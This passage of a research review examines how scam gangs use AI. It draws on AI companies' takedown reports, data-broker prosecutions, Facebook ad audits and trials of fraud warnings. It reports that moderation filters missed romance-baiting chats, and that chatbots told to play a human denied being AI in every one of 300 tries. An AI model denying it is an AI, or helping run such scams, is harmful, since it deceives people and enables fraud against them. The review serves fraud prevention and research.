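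### Who the researchers could interview

*Crime Justice Trends Quarterly* (2026), from the UN's crime research institute, UNICRI, cites an estimate of at least 300,000 people working in the industry. Gressel and colleagues interviewed about one in 2,000 of them. The sample was not random, because charities, survivor networks and field contacts helped find participants, who had to be physically safe and mentally stable. If 34 randomly chosen workers all reported using AI, we could be fairly confident that at least nine in ten workers did. But several of the actual 34 may have come from the same few compounds, so the true share could be lower.

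The finding that nobody had automated the whole scam is weaker than the finding about daily use, because the interviews depend on chat workers who escaped. A gang that had replaced its chat workers with software would have none left to interview, so this method is least likely to find the most automated gangs.

The interviews also provide little information about results. An AI specialist at one syndicate said of LLMs, "It saves us time and makes our scripts more convincing." An insider can easily see that LLMs save time. Without the gang's records, it is much harder to know whether more people paid, and the researchers report no figures on this.

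### Accounts that AI companies closed

AI companies can read what scammers type into their products, so they don't have to rely on anyone's memory. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. They mostly used ChatGPT to translate, write messages and create social media content for existing scams. One network invited people to WhatsApp groups where half a dozen accounts discussed investing. One account posed as an expert and the others as investors with varying degrees of confidence. The scammers had translated the whole conversation from Chinese in a single block. It imitated the vouching in affinity fraud, except that the target had never met any of the people who seemed to be making money.

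OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the most automated scam in these reports. A network in Cambodia advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men. The ads linked to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and asked what kind of woman and relationship the man wanted. Automated messages and staff using ChatGPT then continued the conversation on Telegram, until a "mentor" pressed the man to make increasingly large payments. The network also used ChatGPT to write daily reports that listed how much it hoped to take from each target at the end of the scam.

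This goes further than what most insiders described, because software handled the first conversation. But people joined the conversation before any large payment, and the gang still employed Indonesian speakers. It used ChatGPT to translate between these workers and their Chinese-speaking supervisors, which allowed the supervisors to manage native speakers without replacing them.

OpenAI's second Cambodian case is more closely related to elder fraud. Scammers posed as law firms that could recover money lost in earlier scams, a scheme that the FBI had warned targeted vulnerable people, particularly the elderly. They used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages, asking for "American English" or the style of a lawyer, but also to make a fake New York bar association card. They drew up confidentiality agreements to discourage victims from seeking help from outsiders, whom routine activity theory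 would call guardians.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes another network, probably around the Cambodian city of Poipet, that ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams at the same time. Its users also kept records of workers' debts and fines, and some of their conversations referred to apparent detention and escape attempts. The network used AI for tasks ranging from forging passports to office paperwork, but it apparently still used forced labor.

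Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a network of fake dating apps. Anthropic describes these cases as the most notable and novel it found, not as typical misuse, so they are a poor guide to what most scammers do. Anthropic (2025) included a romance scam bot among its case studies. According to heise online's *Threat report*, romance scammers gave the model personal information and photos that victims had sent, so that it could tailor its replies. The scammers didn't need to compile profiles in advance because victims supplied these details themselves.

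Each company sees only its own service. It can read a victim's messages if the scammer pastes them in, but it can't see payments. OpenAI estimated that the Indonesian network was talking to hundreds of people at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but it based those figures on what the scammers typed and couldn't verify them. The companies probably miss many scammers, because a request to translate a friendly message looks like millions of honest requests. They also can't see what a gang does with an open model on its own computers.

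The companies also have an interest in findings that make their products look less harmful. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them, but it can count only the scam use it recognizes. According to KERO, OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo called the change AI has brought "evolution, not revolution." His view is more believable because the former compound workers, who have no reason to protect OpenAI's reputation, described much the same uses.

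### The claim that AI makes scams 4.5 times more profitable

INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) predicts that AI-enabled fraud will keep growing, partly because it is estimated to be 4.5 times more profitable than other fraud. The report cites a January 2026 Chainalysis blog post for this estimate. PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025* repeats it. The day after the post appeared, Burns Koven gave the Senate committee the underlying figures.

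| Measure | Scams with a payment link to an AI vendor | Scams without one | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average revenue per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median revenue per day | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average transfers received per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

These figures measure revenue, and profit would be what remains after wages, tools and money launderers' fees.

Another limitation is that the table compares gangs that buy specialized tools from criminal suppliers with everyone else. An operation belongs in the first group if blockchain records link it to Chinese vendors, often on Telegram, that sell face-swapping software, deepfakes or LLMs. A gang that pays for ChatGPT with a bank card falls in the second group. All 34 insiders in the interview study described using ChatGPT daily, so the second group probably includes many scammers who use AI.

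Larger gangs are more likely to buy such tools, and this alone could produce the whole difference. Suppose there are 1,000 small gangs that take in $500,000 each and 100 large ones that take in $5 million each, and that AI tools add nothing to anyone's revenue. If 40 of the small gangs and 60 of the large ones buy the tools, the buyers average

(40 × $0.5 million + 60 × $5 million) ÷ 100 = $3.2 million,

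while the others average

(960 × $0.5 million + 40 × $5 million) ÷ 1,000 = $680,000.

The buyers would take in 4.7 times as much even though the tools were useless. These numbers were chosen to be close to the Chainalysis figures, but the underlying assumption that big gangs buy more tools is plausible.

Chainalysis's other comparisons make this explanation more likely. Burns Koven reported that scams using phishing kits (ready-made software for fake websites and messages) were 688 times "more effective in dollar terms" than regular scams, and that those buying social media accounts in bulk were 238 times more effective. It is much more likely that the regular scams include a great many tiny ones than that a phishing kit multiplies a given scammer's income by 688.

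Burns Koven suggested that AI lets scammers manage more victims at once and makes the larger scams more persuasive. The figures fit the first idea better. Dividing daily revenue by daily transfers gives about $138 per transfer for the AI-linked scams and $133 for the others. This estimate is rough because it divides a median by an average, but it suggests that the AI-linked scams receive more payments rather than larger ones. A gang with more workers would show the same pattern.

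AI may still affect revenue, and if many scams in the second group also use it, the comparison could hide part of the effect. A better test would follow each operation before and after its first purchase from an AI vendor and compare it with operations of similar size that hadn't bought anything yet. Chainalysis could try this because it has dated transactions, though gangs might buy tools because they are already growing.

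Later retellings have made the claim stronger. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* describes the figures as "the same operation reaching more people and converting more of them," but Chainalysis compared different operations.

### What INTERPOL and the UN add

INTERPOL also warns that AI agents can plan and carry out entire fraud schemes on their own. It cites Anthropic's 2025 report as an example, and the steps it lists include breaking into systems, choosing valuable data and calculating a ransom. That is extortion by hacking, which doesn't require winning anyone's trust. INTERPOL took both this warning and the profitability claim from companies, so neither is independent confirmation.

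INTERPOL rates the global risk of financial fraud as high, based on how police in its member countries said they expect fraud to develop over the next three to five years. It also reports that countries issued 54% more fraud-related alerts through its system in 2025 than in 2024, but the increase may reflect more police work as well as more fraud.

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimates that people in Australia, New Zealand, and East and Southeast Asia lost $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion to scams in 2025, as McPherson reported for Reuters. UNODC (2024) had estimated 2023 losses in East and Southeast Asia at $18 billion to $37 billion. The low end of the later range is more than twice the high end of the earlier one, but the later estimate covers more countries and may use different methods. Neither estimate separates scams that used AI from those that didn't.

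According to OCCRP's *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy*, UNODC documented criminals' use of generative AI, deepfakes and automated fraud. JURIST's *UN report exposes explosive growth of Southeast Asian crime syndicates* (2026) describes AI as fundamental to the growth in cybercrime, but examples of use can't establish that. UNODC and INTERPOL also have a reason to stress new and alarming technology, because they want governments to cooperate more and spend more on enforcement. Their information is more useful on matters that police and survivors see directly, such as where compounds open and whom gangs recruit.

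### Language, personas and targeted communities

Scam operations use LLMs to translate, polish messages and write in the voice of invented people. Former workers and AI companies both describe these uses, from separate evidence. AI also helps the operations produce more messages, although nobody has measured how many more, or how many more people reply as a result.

It is less certain whether translation has let gangs reach new language communities. INTERPOL reports growing demand for Spanish and Portuguese speakers in Southeast Asian compounds as gangs target South America. If ChatGPT had made native speakers unnecessary, demand for them should be falling, at least for languages that LLMs write well. Gangs may still want people who can speak on the phone or notice when a translated message sounds wrong.

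The evidence does not establish that gangs use AI to choose which communities to target. In the best-documented cases of targeting, the scammers seem to have chosen the audience themselves. The Indonesian network used advertising keywords such as "golf," "yachts" and "fine dining." Another network that OpenAI closed often approached American men in their forties who worked in medicine by replying to their posts about golf. The scammers seem to have been looking for people with money, then using AI to write the messages.

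Anthropic's 2025 report describes the closest case to automated victim selection, in which a criminal used AI to analyze logs from data-stealing malware and profile the victims. These people were in the logs because the malware had taken their data, not because they shared a church or a language.

INTERPOL reports that investment fraudsters in Asia and the Pacific tailor their pitches to victims' religious, ethnic or national identities and deliver them in victims' own languages. It gives no example and doesn't attribute the tailoring to AI. Its clearest account of fraud within communities comes from West and Central Africa, where trafficking networks recruit students and unemployed people, mostly aged 16 to 25, with promises of work or study abroad, then force them to deceive their own relatives and friends. The networks rely on the recruits' family ties and need no technology beyond messaging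 apps and mobile payments.

Automated targeting of communities could exist without appearing in any of this evidence. Gressel and colleagues studied compounds that mostly contact strangers in bulk, and the five victims they interviewed all came from one Chinese support group. AI companies could look for it more directly by searching the accounts they have closed for requests to compile lists of congregations or immigrant associations, or to sort stolen data by surname, language or age. A published count of such requests, alongside the number of translation requests, would be far better evidence than a few notable cases.

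## How advertising systems and data lists select victims

The Southeast Asian gangs seem to choose their audiences themselves and use AI mainly to write to them. A fraudster can also pay a company to find likely victims. Marketing firms sold this service to mail fraudsters for years before ChatGPT existed, and social media platforms now do something similar for anyone who buys an ad. In both cases software predicts who will respond, so a fraud can reach older people or an immigrant community without anyone choosing to target them.

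### Lists of people who respond

In 2020 and 2021 the US Department of Justice brought criminal cases against three companies that supplied names and addresses to mail fraudsters. Some of the fraudsters' letters announced a large prize and asked for a fee, often $20. Others came from a supposed psychic who claimed to have had a vision about the recipient. People who paid got nothing of value. The figures below come from the department's *Marketing Company Agrees to Pay $150 Million for Facilitating Elder Fraud*, *Justice Department Recognizes World Elder Abuse Awareness Day* and *List Brokerage Firm Pleads Guilty To Facilitating Elder Fraud Schemes*.

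| Company | Service | Years | People on the lists | Agreed penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epsilon | Predicted who would respond | 2008–2017 | More than 30 million | $150 million, of which $127.5 million for victims |
| KBM | Predicted who would respond | 2012–2018 | Millions | $42 million, of which $33.5 million for victims |
| Macromark | Brokered existing lists | 2005–2016 | Millions | $1 million in forfeiture and fines, three years' probation |

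Epsilon, one of the world's largest marketing companies, built lists for each client from other clients' records. According to the indictment of two of its managers, *United States of America v. Robert Reger and David Lytle* (2022), a new client generally had to pay and provide information about its existing customers. Epsilon then compiled a list of people likely to respond, mainly using data from clients in the same industry. For a sweepstakes fraudster, those clients included other sweepstakes fraudsters, so Epsilon used data about the people one fraudster had deceived to find victims for another. Some of the data came from charities and other honest clients, so a person could get onto a list by donating through the mail.

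KBM's system worked much the same way. It pooled data on more than 100 million US households from at least 2,500 clients, according to the charges in *United States of America v. KBM Group, LLC* (2021). When a colleague circulated a new client's letter promising a $45,000 check, the unit's general manager replied, "Who responds to this stuff?? Obviously we have those people."

Macromark matched fraudsters with existing mailing lists. It kept samples of its clients' letters and used them to recommend lists, because a fraudulent letter usually worked best on people who had fallen for a similar one, according to *United States of America v. Macromark, Inc* (2020). It also helped clients sell the names of their own victims. In 2012 a list owner refused to supply names for one mailing after hearing from a man whose wife had Alzheimer's and believed she had won. Macromark kept supplying lists for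 such letters for four more years.

These schemes relied on microtargeting and used hardly any personalization. The letters looked personal, but thousands of people got the same text with their own name filled in.

The cases also include a record of what people paid, which most evidence on targeting lacks. One client bought nearly 100 lists from Epsilon and took more than $23.7 million from over 218,000 people, or roughly $109 each, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Epsilon Senior Executive and Sales Manager Both Sentenced for Selling Data*. More than 12,000 of them paid over 20 times. If each payment was about $20, those 12,000 people were under 6% of the victims but paid about a fifth of the money.

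The cost of postage explains why a list was worth buying. Lytle, one of the Epsilon managers, described a client who charged $20 and sent the buyer about 50 cents' worth of paper and postage in return, leaving about $19.50 from each payer. If the original letter also cost 50 cents to send, the client would need more than one recipient in 39 to pay to make a profit, which would be unlikely with randomly chosen households. An email that costs a hundredth of a cent would break even if one recipient in 195,000 paid. Cheap messages should therefore make lists less necessary, although a fraudster whose staff can talk to only a few people would still want to know whom to choose.

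Nobody compared these lists with random mailings, so the cases don't show how much the predictions helped. Most clients presumably kept buying because the lists worked. One client, which claimed 178,000 customers when it signed up, stopped mailing about three months later. Lytle guessed that either "they went to jail" or the returns had disappointed it.

The court papers describe the victims as largely elderly but don't describe the software as selecting for age. The software selected people who answered letters like these, and many of them were old. Older people may be more used to opening mail and writing checks.

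Brokering sweepstakes or astrology lists for honest mailings is legal, as Macromark's *Consent Decree and Final Judgment* notes. The crime was supplying lists to clients whom employees knew to be fraudulent. Reger, the senior manager at Epsilon, wrote of one client, "We all knew he was crooked." A court sentenced him to ten years in prison and Lytle to four. In January 2026, both asked a federal appeals court to overturn their convictions, and the judges questioned the conspiracy case against one of them, according to Konieczny's *10th Circ. Asked To Overturn Mail Scam Fraud Convictions* (2026).

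Epsilon's compensation fund has returned $122 million to more than 200,000 people, about $600 each. Few fraud victims recover such a large share of their losses.

### How an ad finds its audience

A fraudster who advertises on social media doesn't need a broker. *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (Ali, Goetzen and colleagues, 2023) divides the advertising process into two phases. In the targeting phase, the advertiser sets a budget, picks a goal such as purchases, and says which users may see the ad. The default on Facebook at the time was every adult in the United States, about 267 million people. In the delivery phase, the platform decides which of those people see the ad. Platforms hold an auction for each slot, and an ad has an advantage if the software rates it as relevant to the user.

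A simplified example with invented numbers shows how an ad auction can sort people by age. The platform values each ad at the advertiser's bid multiplied by the chance that the user responds. A fraudster bids $50 for each person who signs up for a fake pension supplement, while an honest shoe company's ad is worth 3 cents whoever sees it.

| User | Predicted chance of signing up | Value of the fake pension ad | Ad shown |
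| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 30 | 0.02% | 1 cent | Shoes |
| Aged 72 | 0.1% | 5 cents | Fake pension |

Although the fraudster never mentioned age, the system bases its predictions on earlier responses to this ad and similar ones, so each sign-up from a retired person makes other retired people slightly more likely to see it. The predictions also depend on what each user has done. If the 30-year-old clicks on a few similar offers and his predicted chance rises to 0.1%, he will start seeing the pension ad too. Macromark recommended the names of previous victims for much the same reason.

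*The Patterns of Digital Deception* (2024) cites interviews that Zeke Faux of Bloomberg did in 2018 with successful scam advertisers. These advertisers once had to guess which fake endorsement would work on which group, but Faux concluded, "Now Facebook does that work for them."

Advertisers can also upload a list of customers and ask the platform for a "lookalike audience" of other users with similar characteristics. A fraudster can do this with a list of past victims. Ali and colleagues found that, for every type of ad they studied, advertisers used lookalike audiences more often than lists of the specific people they wanted to reach.

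None of this requires generative AI, but with it a fraudster who used to write three versions of an ad can produce 300, in several languages. The platform's ad system then finds which version works on whom. An ad in Haitian Creole would end up being shown mostly to Haitian Creole speakers, because hardly anyone else would click on it. Nobody seems to have measured how many more people respond as a result.

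### Which Facebook users saw more scam ads

Ali and colleagues ran the main audit of who sees scam ads. Between November 2021 and September 2022, they paid Facebook users to install a browser extension for three months. It recorded the ads in their news feeds and Facebook's explanation of how each advertiser had chosen its audience. Of the 184 people who enrolled, 132 saw enough ads to analyze. The researchers and two trained students labeled 32,587 of the ads by hand. They checked advertisers' websites and customer reviews before calling an ad deceptive, a label that covered potential scams, false claims and predatory business practices.

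Only 542 ads, or 1.8%, were deceptive, but 36 of the 132 participants received 80% of the deceptive ads shown. By comparison, 80% of ordinary ads went to 60 participants.

The researchers then estimated how the mix of ads varied with age, race, ethnicity, gender and education, both for all ads and for only those that the advertiser had left open to every US adult. In the second set, differences between groups should come from Facebook's delivery system, because the advertiser had expressed no preference. The table shows differences in percentage points, and "unclear" means the difference could easily be due to chance.

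| Group | Deceptive, all ads | Deceptive, untargeted ads | Clickbait, all ads | Clickbait, untargeted ads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Born before 1980 | +1.1 | +1.1 (unclear) | +1.7 | +4.1 |
| Hispanic | +0.5 (unclear) | +2.8 | −0.7 (unclear) | −2.1 (unclear) |
| Black | +0.6 (unclear) | +0.7 (unclear) | +1.3 | +1.1 (unclear) |

Around 8 in every 1,000 ads shown to white men under about 40 without a degree were deceptive, compared with an estimated 19 in 1,000 for otherwise similar men born before 1980. Both figures are imprecise.

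The study found that "problematic" ads made up a larger share of what older participants saw, by 5.1 percentage points. People often cite this broader finding, but deceptive ads account for only about a fifth of the gap. The category also includes ads for credit cards, loans, alcohol and weight-loss programs, many of them honest.

The evidence that Facebook's own system steered scams toward older people is also weaker than the study's summary suggests. The evidence is good for clickbait, but for deceptive ads the age difference among untargeted ads was not statistically clear. At least part of the gap came from the advertisers, since those behind deceptive and clickbait ads included older age groups more often than ordinary advertisers did. This looks like deliberate targeting by some of them.

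The result for Hispanic participants is the most relevant to immigrant communities. It suggests that Facebook's system caused the gap, which was clear only when advertisers had not chosen an audience. But the result depends on 16 people and very few ads. If about a fifth of the 542 deceptive ads were untargeted, as in the data overall, there were only about 115, fewer than one per participant. The researchers also tested six traits against six ad categories, so one or two of the 36 comparisons should look significant by chance. They did not report which languages the ads were in.

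The study uses "older" differently from the fraud statistics. Only 44 active participants were born before 1980, and the youngest of them were in their early forties, so the study can't support separate conclusions about people over 60. It also covered only desktop computers and excluded people who use ad blockers.

Advertisers reached some participants through interests that Facebook had inferred, including "Evangelicalism" and "Judaism." A fraudster could therefore have targeted a faith community directly. Ali and colleagues don't report whether any deceptive ads were targeted this way, and nearly three-quarters of all the ads used no interests.

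The data are more than four years old, and nobody appears to have repeated the test for scam ads, though later work has examined ad delivery for other products. *Into the Unknown* (2026) studied a real Google campaign that offered resources to small business owners and found that, in some contexts, Google showed the ads disproportionately to users it had labeled male. The paper also reviews earlier audits, including one that found ads for predatory colleges went more often to Black users than to white users. These audits show that skewed delivery isn't limited to scams or to Facebook, but they are weak evidence of how many scam ads a 70-year-old sees today.

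### Meta's internal documents

Much of the newer evidence comes from internal documents at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* (November 2025) reported that Meta had projected in late 2024 that about 10% of its revenue for the year, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. That total includes ads for illegal casinos and prohibited medical products, so the share from fraud alone is smaller.

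Meta estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, according to PPC Land's *Meta charged suspected fraudsters premium rates while earning billions from scam ads*. Meta banned an advertiser only when its systems predicted fraud with at least 95% certainty. Below that level, it charged suspected fraudsters more for their ads.

If the surcharge lowers the fraudster's standing in the auction, it could mean that fewer people see the scam, but that those who still see it are the ones most likely to fall for it. In the invented example above, suppose the surcharge halves the weight of his $50 bid. The pension ad is then worth only 2.5 cents when the user is the 72-year-old, so the shoe company wins that slot. But the fraudster still wins the slot for anyone whose predicted chance of signing up is above 0.12%. The reporting on the documents doesn't give enough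 detail about Meta's auction to show whether this happens on Facebook.

The documents also describe how clicks affect which ads people see. Particle.news' *Leak Alleges Meta Drew $16 Billion From ‘High‑Risk’ Ads in 2024* summarizes Reuters as reporting that Meta's personalization tended to show people more high-risk ads after they clicked on one. Ars Technica's *Bombshell report exposes how Meta relied on scam ad profits* (2025) goes a little further and describes Meta as targeting the ads at the users most likely to click. Both descriptions fit an ordinary ad system, which would respond the same way to clicks on ads for legitimate products.

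Meta's documents are better evidence about how the system works than an outside audit could provide, because Meta can see every ad and every click. They are much weaker evidence about older people, because the published accounts don't break the 15 billion ads down by age, language or ethnicity. People who click on one fake offer will see more of them whatever their age, and it is unclear which age group clicks more.

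A Meta presentation from May 2025 estimated that the company's platforms were involved in a third of successful scams in the United States, according to Particle.news. That is closer to a measure of harm, but it presumably includes scams that begin with a stranger's message on WhatsApp as well as those that begin with an ad.

Meta disputes how Reuters characterized the documents and says it has reduced scam reports and removed scam ads, according to Today's General Counsel's *Meta's Expanding Exposure to Scam Ads*. A fall in reports could mean that users see fewer scams or that fewer users report them.

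### Lawsuits and AI-made ads

The attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, alleging that it knowingly profited from scam ads. The Next Web (2026) reports that attorneys general from both parties had warned the company about impersonation ads six months earlier. In May 2026 Santa Clara County also sued Meta, on behalf of all California residents. The county wants restitution, damages and an order to stop the alleged practices, according to Insurance Journal's *California County Suing Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026).

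The county alleges that Meta's AI tools actively target "vulnerable consumers," according to Al Jazeera's *California county scam ad lawsuit adds to mounting Meta legal woes*. BLB&G's *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution* (2026), which announces the suit, states that seniors are hit hardest and that Meta's platforms contributed to more than $2.5 billion in Californian losses in 2024. "Contributed to" could cover a large share of that money or a small one. These are a plaintiff's allegations, but the lawsuit could produce better evidence than Reuters or Ali and colleagues had, because a court can order Meta to hand over data on ad delivery by age.

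Another complaint cites ads offering free government iPhones and "$1,400 checks" based on the viewer's year of birth, and alleges that many scam ads use AI-generated video, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Meta scam ad lawsuit alleges company profited billions while misleading users*. An offer that depends on year of birth makes viewers sort themselves by age, and the delivery system can then learn from whoever clicks. A fake Medicare offer would sort viewers by age even more efficiently, because most people on Medicare are 65 or older.

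The FBI has described AI-made videos of celebrities endorsing fake investments, so deepfake ads do exist. The examples in the complaint don't include figures on who saw them, so they don't show how often older people see such ads. A video of a trusted television doctor may also work as well on a worried 45-year-old as on an older person.

### Exposure, losses and intent

The mailing-list cases document losses without a comparison group. The Facebook audit by Ali and colleagues had a comparison group, but it recorded only which ads appeared on people's screens, not who clicked or paid. Many participants evidently recognized the ads as deceptive. Participants overall said they disliked 49% of the deceptive ads, compared with 29% of ordinary ones, and the odds that they would call an ad a scam were about twice as high for deceptive ads.

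Older people seem to encounter more scams in general but lose money about as often as younger people. The same may be true of scam ads, so greater exposure to them doesn't necessarily mean greater losses.

Skewed exposure is also weak evidence of intent. Emails prove that Epsilon's managers knew they were selling names to fraudsters. On a social media platform, however, scams can become concentrated on lonely widows without anyone choosing to target them, because the fraudster may want only sign-ups and the platform may want only ads that get responses. Selecting older age groups for a deceptive ad is clearer evidence of intent, but some advertisers may do so for an ordinary reason, such as selling a product that younger people can't buy.

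Meta and the banks could measure losses together. Meta knows who saw and clicked on each ad it later removed as fraudulent, and banks know which customers reported paying a scammer. Matching these records for even one large bank would show how many payments follow from every 1,000 ad views at each age, and whether people who see more scam ads because they clicked on one lose more money. Neither Meta nor the banks have an obvious reason to volunteer, since the results could be used to decide who should repay victims.

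## Tests of defenses

A fraud attempt can fail at several points. A filter may block the message, the recipient may ignore it, someone may raise the alarm during the conversation, or a bank may hold the payment. AI is most likely to weaken the defenses that depend on noticing something odd about a message.

### Filters

Czybik and colleagues sent 3,949 phishing emails through a university's commercial spam filter and threat management system, which flagged only one. Human-written emails got through as easily as AI-written ones, so AI isn't the main reason the filters failed. The emails carried no malware and linked to a harmless page, so the filters had less to detect than if the emails had linked to a fake login page. But a fraudster who only wants a reply doesn't need a malicious link either.

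The researchers think a filter could have caught their campaign by its sender names, because the same few invented people wrote to thousands of staff. An LLM can easily vary the wording, but the fraudster still needs believable addresses to send from. A fraudster writing to a congregation of 150 would leave less of a pattern than one writing to a whole university.

AI developers also use filters to check what their chatbots write. Gressel and colleagues ran three of these filters on 250 invented conversations of each type below. The romance-baiting conversations covered seven days of chat, up to when a gang would start asking for money. The overpayment scams involved a fake refund.

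| Filter | Tax scams flagged | Overpayment scams flagged | Romance baiting flagged | Ordinary chats flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 97.6% | 75.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| Moderation API (OpenAI) | 0% | 0% | 18.8% | 0.4% |
| Perspective API (Google) | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 0% |

Every flag on a romance-baiting conversation was a mistake. One filter flagged a friendly remark about "rooting for your awkwardness" as harassment. Two of the three filters are designed to detect abuse rather than fraud, so they unsurprisingly missed the tax scams too. Llama Guard's result is more informative, because it can evidently recognize a scam that uses threats but did not flag a week of kind messages. A model wrote all the conversations, and real ones might contain more clues.

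The same researchers told models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to play a human, then asked them in five ways whether they were AI. None of them admitted it in 300 attempts. If an online friend denies being a bot, the denial is therefore not reliable evidence that the friend is human.

### Lessons and warnings

Phishing advice used to include looking for spelling mistakes and clumsy grammar. That advice now fails against scammers who use LLMs, and it may do harm if people take a well-written message as a sign of honesty. Lessons about what the sender is offering should hold up better.

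*Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?* (Burke, Kieffer and colleagues, 2021) tested an investment-fraud lesson on 1,976 US adults. A third watched a three-minute video, a third read the same content, and a third got no lesson. The lesson covered five techniques that fraudsters use: promising huge returns, posing as an expert, claiming that many similar people have already invested, creating urgency, and doing small favors to make the target feel obliged. Everyone then judged three investment offers, two of them adapted from real frauds.

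| Average answer | No lesson | Text | Video |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Willingness to invest in the frauds (1–10) | 5.41 | 3.03 | 3.21 |
| Willingness to invest in the real offer (1–10) | 5.14 | 4.51 | 4.80 |
| Expected chance of losing money in the frauds | 28.8% | 55.7% | 54.6% |

People who got no lesson liked the frauds slightly better than the real investment. The lessons made people a little warier of the real investment, but the effect on their view of the frauds was several times larger.

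Six months later, the effect of a single lesson had disappeared. An effect remained only among people who had received a reminder after three months, in whichever format they hadn't seen before. This is not conclusive evidence that repetition matters, because the reminded group had its latest lesson three months earlier, while the others had theirs six months earlier. Nobody measured the effect of a single lesson after three months.

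The text version may also have backfired for people with lower financial literacy or cognitive ability. Six months later, those who had only read the text gave lower estimates of their risk of losing money to the frauds than similar people who had no lesson. Burke and colleagues found no such problem with the video. Some of the people who most need the lesson might therefore benefit least from a mailed leaflet.

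Most of this lesson still applies when scammers use AI, because a promise of 10% a week is suspicious even in perfect Haitian Creole. AI can produce a fake expert and a chat group of happy investors, but the lesson teaches people to treat those as warning signs. The lesson is harder to apply to affinity fraud, where the happy investors may be real and some may be the target's relatives.

Nobody in this trial risked any money. The best evidence on real payments comes from the US Postal Inspection Service, which intercepts mail to fraudsters and so knows who has just tried to pay one. *Calling All Fraud Fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 2,253 victims, run with the service. Households in the control group got their payment envelopes back, according to NAPSA (2025), the association of US adult protective services. A second group also got a letter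 telling them that they had paid a scam and how to recognize the next one. A third group got the letter and five further "Fraud Fighter" mailings, two weeks apart. For four months, inspectors checked whether new payments to fraudsters came from the same addresses.

In *A Fraud Awareness Mail Campaign Significantly Reduces Rates of Revictimization*, DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues (2024) report that the single letter reduced the share of households that paid again by 8.6% and the series of mailings reduced it by 22.4%. Langton and colleagues put the full campaign's effect at five percentage points. If both describe the same comparison, about 22% of untreated households paid again within four months, compared with about 17% of those that got all the mailings. The single letter would then have prevented another payment in about two households in 100, a difference too small for a trial of this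 size to distinguish from chance.

The last mailing went out about ten weeks after the first letter, so reminders were still arriving for most of the four months. Whether people stay careful after the mailings stop is an open question. Inspectors also saw only the mail, so a household that switched from sweepstakes letters to a telephone scam would count as a success. Still, this is the only trial of fraud education covered here that measured people's decisions about sending their own money.

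In September 2020 the Danish bank Spar Nord sent a message through its online banking portal to customers over 40, warning them not to give personal information or login codes to callers posing as the bank, the police or the tax office. Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda (2024), in *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?*, compared 247 fraud victims with 1,200 other customers, before and after the message and above and below the age limit. They found no sign that the message worked. Afterward, the share of fraud victims rose more among customers over 40 than among younger customers.

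With so few victims, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The warning may also have led more victims to recognize and report fraud, which would hide part of any effect. But the message was well matched to the threat, since 149 of the 247 cases were phone scams aimed at login details, and it made no visible difference. One of the bank's fraud experts found it odd for a bank to tell people not to trust callers who say they are from a bank.

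The postal campaign probably did better because it sent repeated mailings telling people who had just paid a scammer that they had done so. AI could make such personalized warnings cheaper too, provided the sender knows who has recently been a victim.

Warnings by phone have also worked, at least for a few weeks. According to Jensen and colleagues, Scheibe and colleagues (2014) had volunteers call 895 past fraud victims and either warn them about a particular scam, warn them about a different one, or ask about television. The Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* describes the callers as older volunteers at a center run by AARP, the US organization for older people. Two or four weeks later, a caller tried a mock scam on the same people. Both warnings helped. The warning about the same scam led to more outright refusals, but its effect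 seemed to fade, while the effect of the warning about a different scam did not. If LLMs let scammers change their story every week, a warning about one story would quickly become outdated.

The newest trial, *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested an LLM as a training partner with 144 people aged 50 and over, recruited through a community center in China. All participants read material about common fraud tactics, such as promising high returns with low risk. Some then chatted with GPT-4o playing a scammer, some tried to talk GPT-4o out of falling for a scam, and some read a finished scam conversation. The control group did nothing more.

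People who had chatted with the scammer or helped the victim were clearly better than the control group at identifying the tactics in a new scam conversation, and those who had helped the victim did best. Of their chats, 90% included all three tactics in the lesson plan, compared with 35% of the chats with the scammer. Many people who chatted with the scammer lost interest and stopped replying, which is the right response to a scammer but gave them less to learn from.

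About a month later, 84 participants took another test, and the groups no longer differed significantly. The trained groups' scores had hardly changed while the control group's had risen slightly, so the result doesn't clearly show that the training had faded. The smaller sample could also have hidden a real difference. Every test conversation was a scam, so the trial didn't test whether the training made people suspicious of honest messages. More than half of the participants were in their fifties, and only five were 80 or older.

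Training for one kind of scam may not carry over to others. *Ability to Detect Digital Risks*, a study of a digital safety course for older adults, found gains mainly in spotting misinformation. These gains did not depend on participants' risk of dementia. At Braunschweig, staff clicked on 5.3% and 7.0% of the emails in two phishing exercises in 2024, then on 4.1% of a similar generic email in the later experiment. The drop may reflect better awareness or more people being on vacation. The same staff clicked on about 10% of the AI-personalized emails.

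### Warnings inside a community

No trial seems to have tested fraud warnings given by clergy, by ethnic newspapers and radio, or in the language of an immigrant community. The nearest evidence comes from two trials, which showed that older volunteers can warn other older people by phone and that a community center in China could get 144 people to complete half an hour of training. Neither trial involved a minority language or a congregation.

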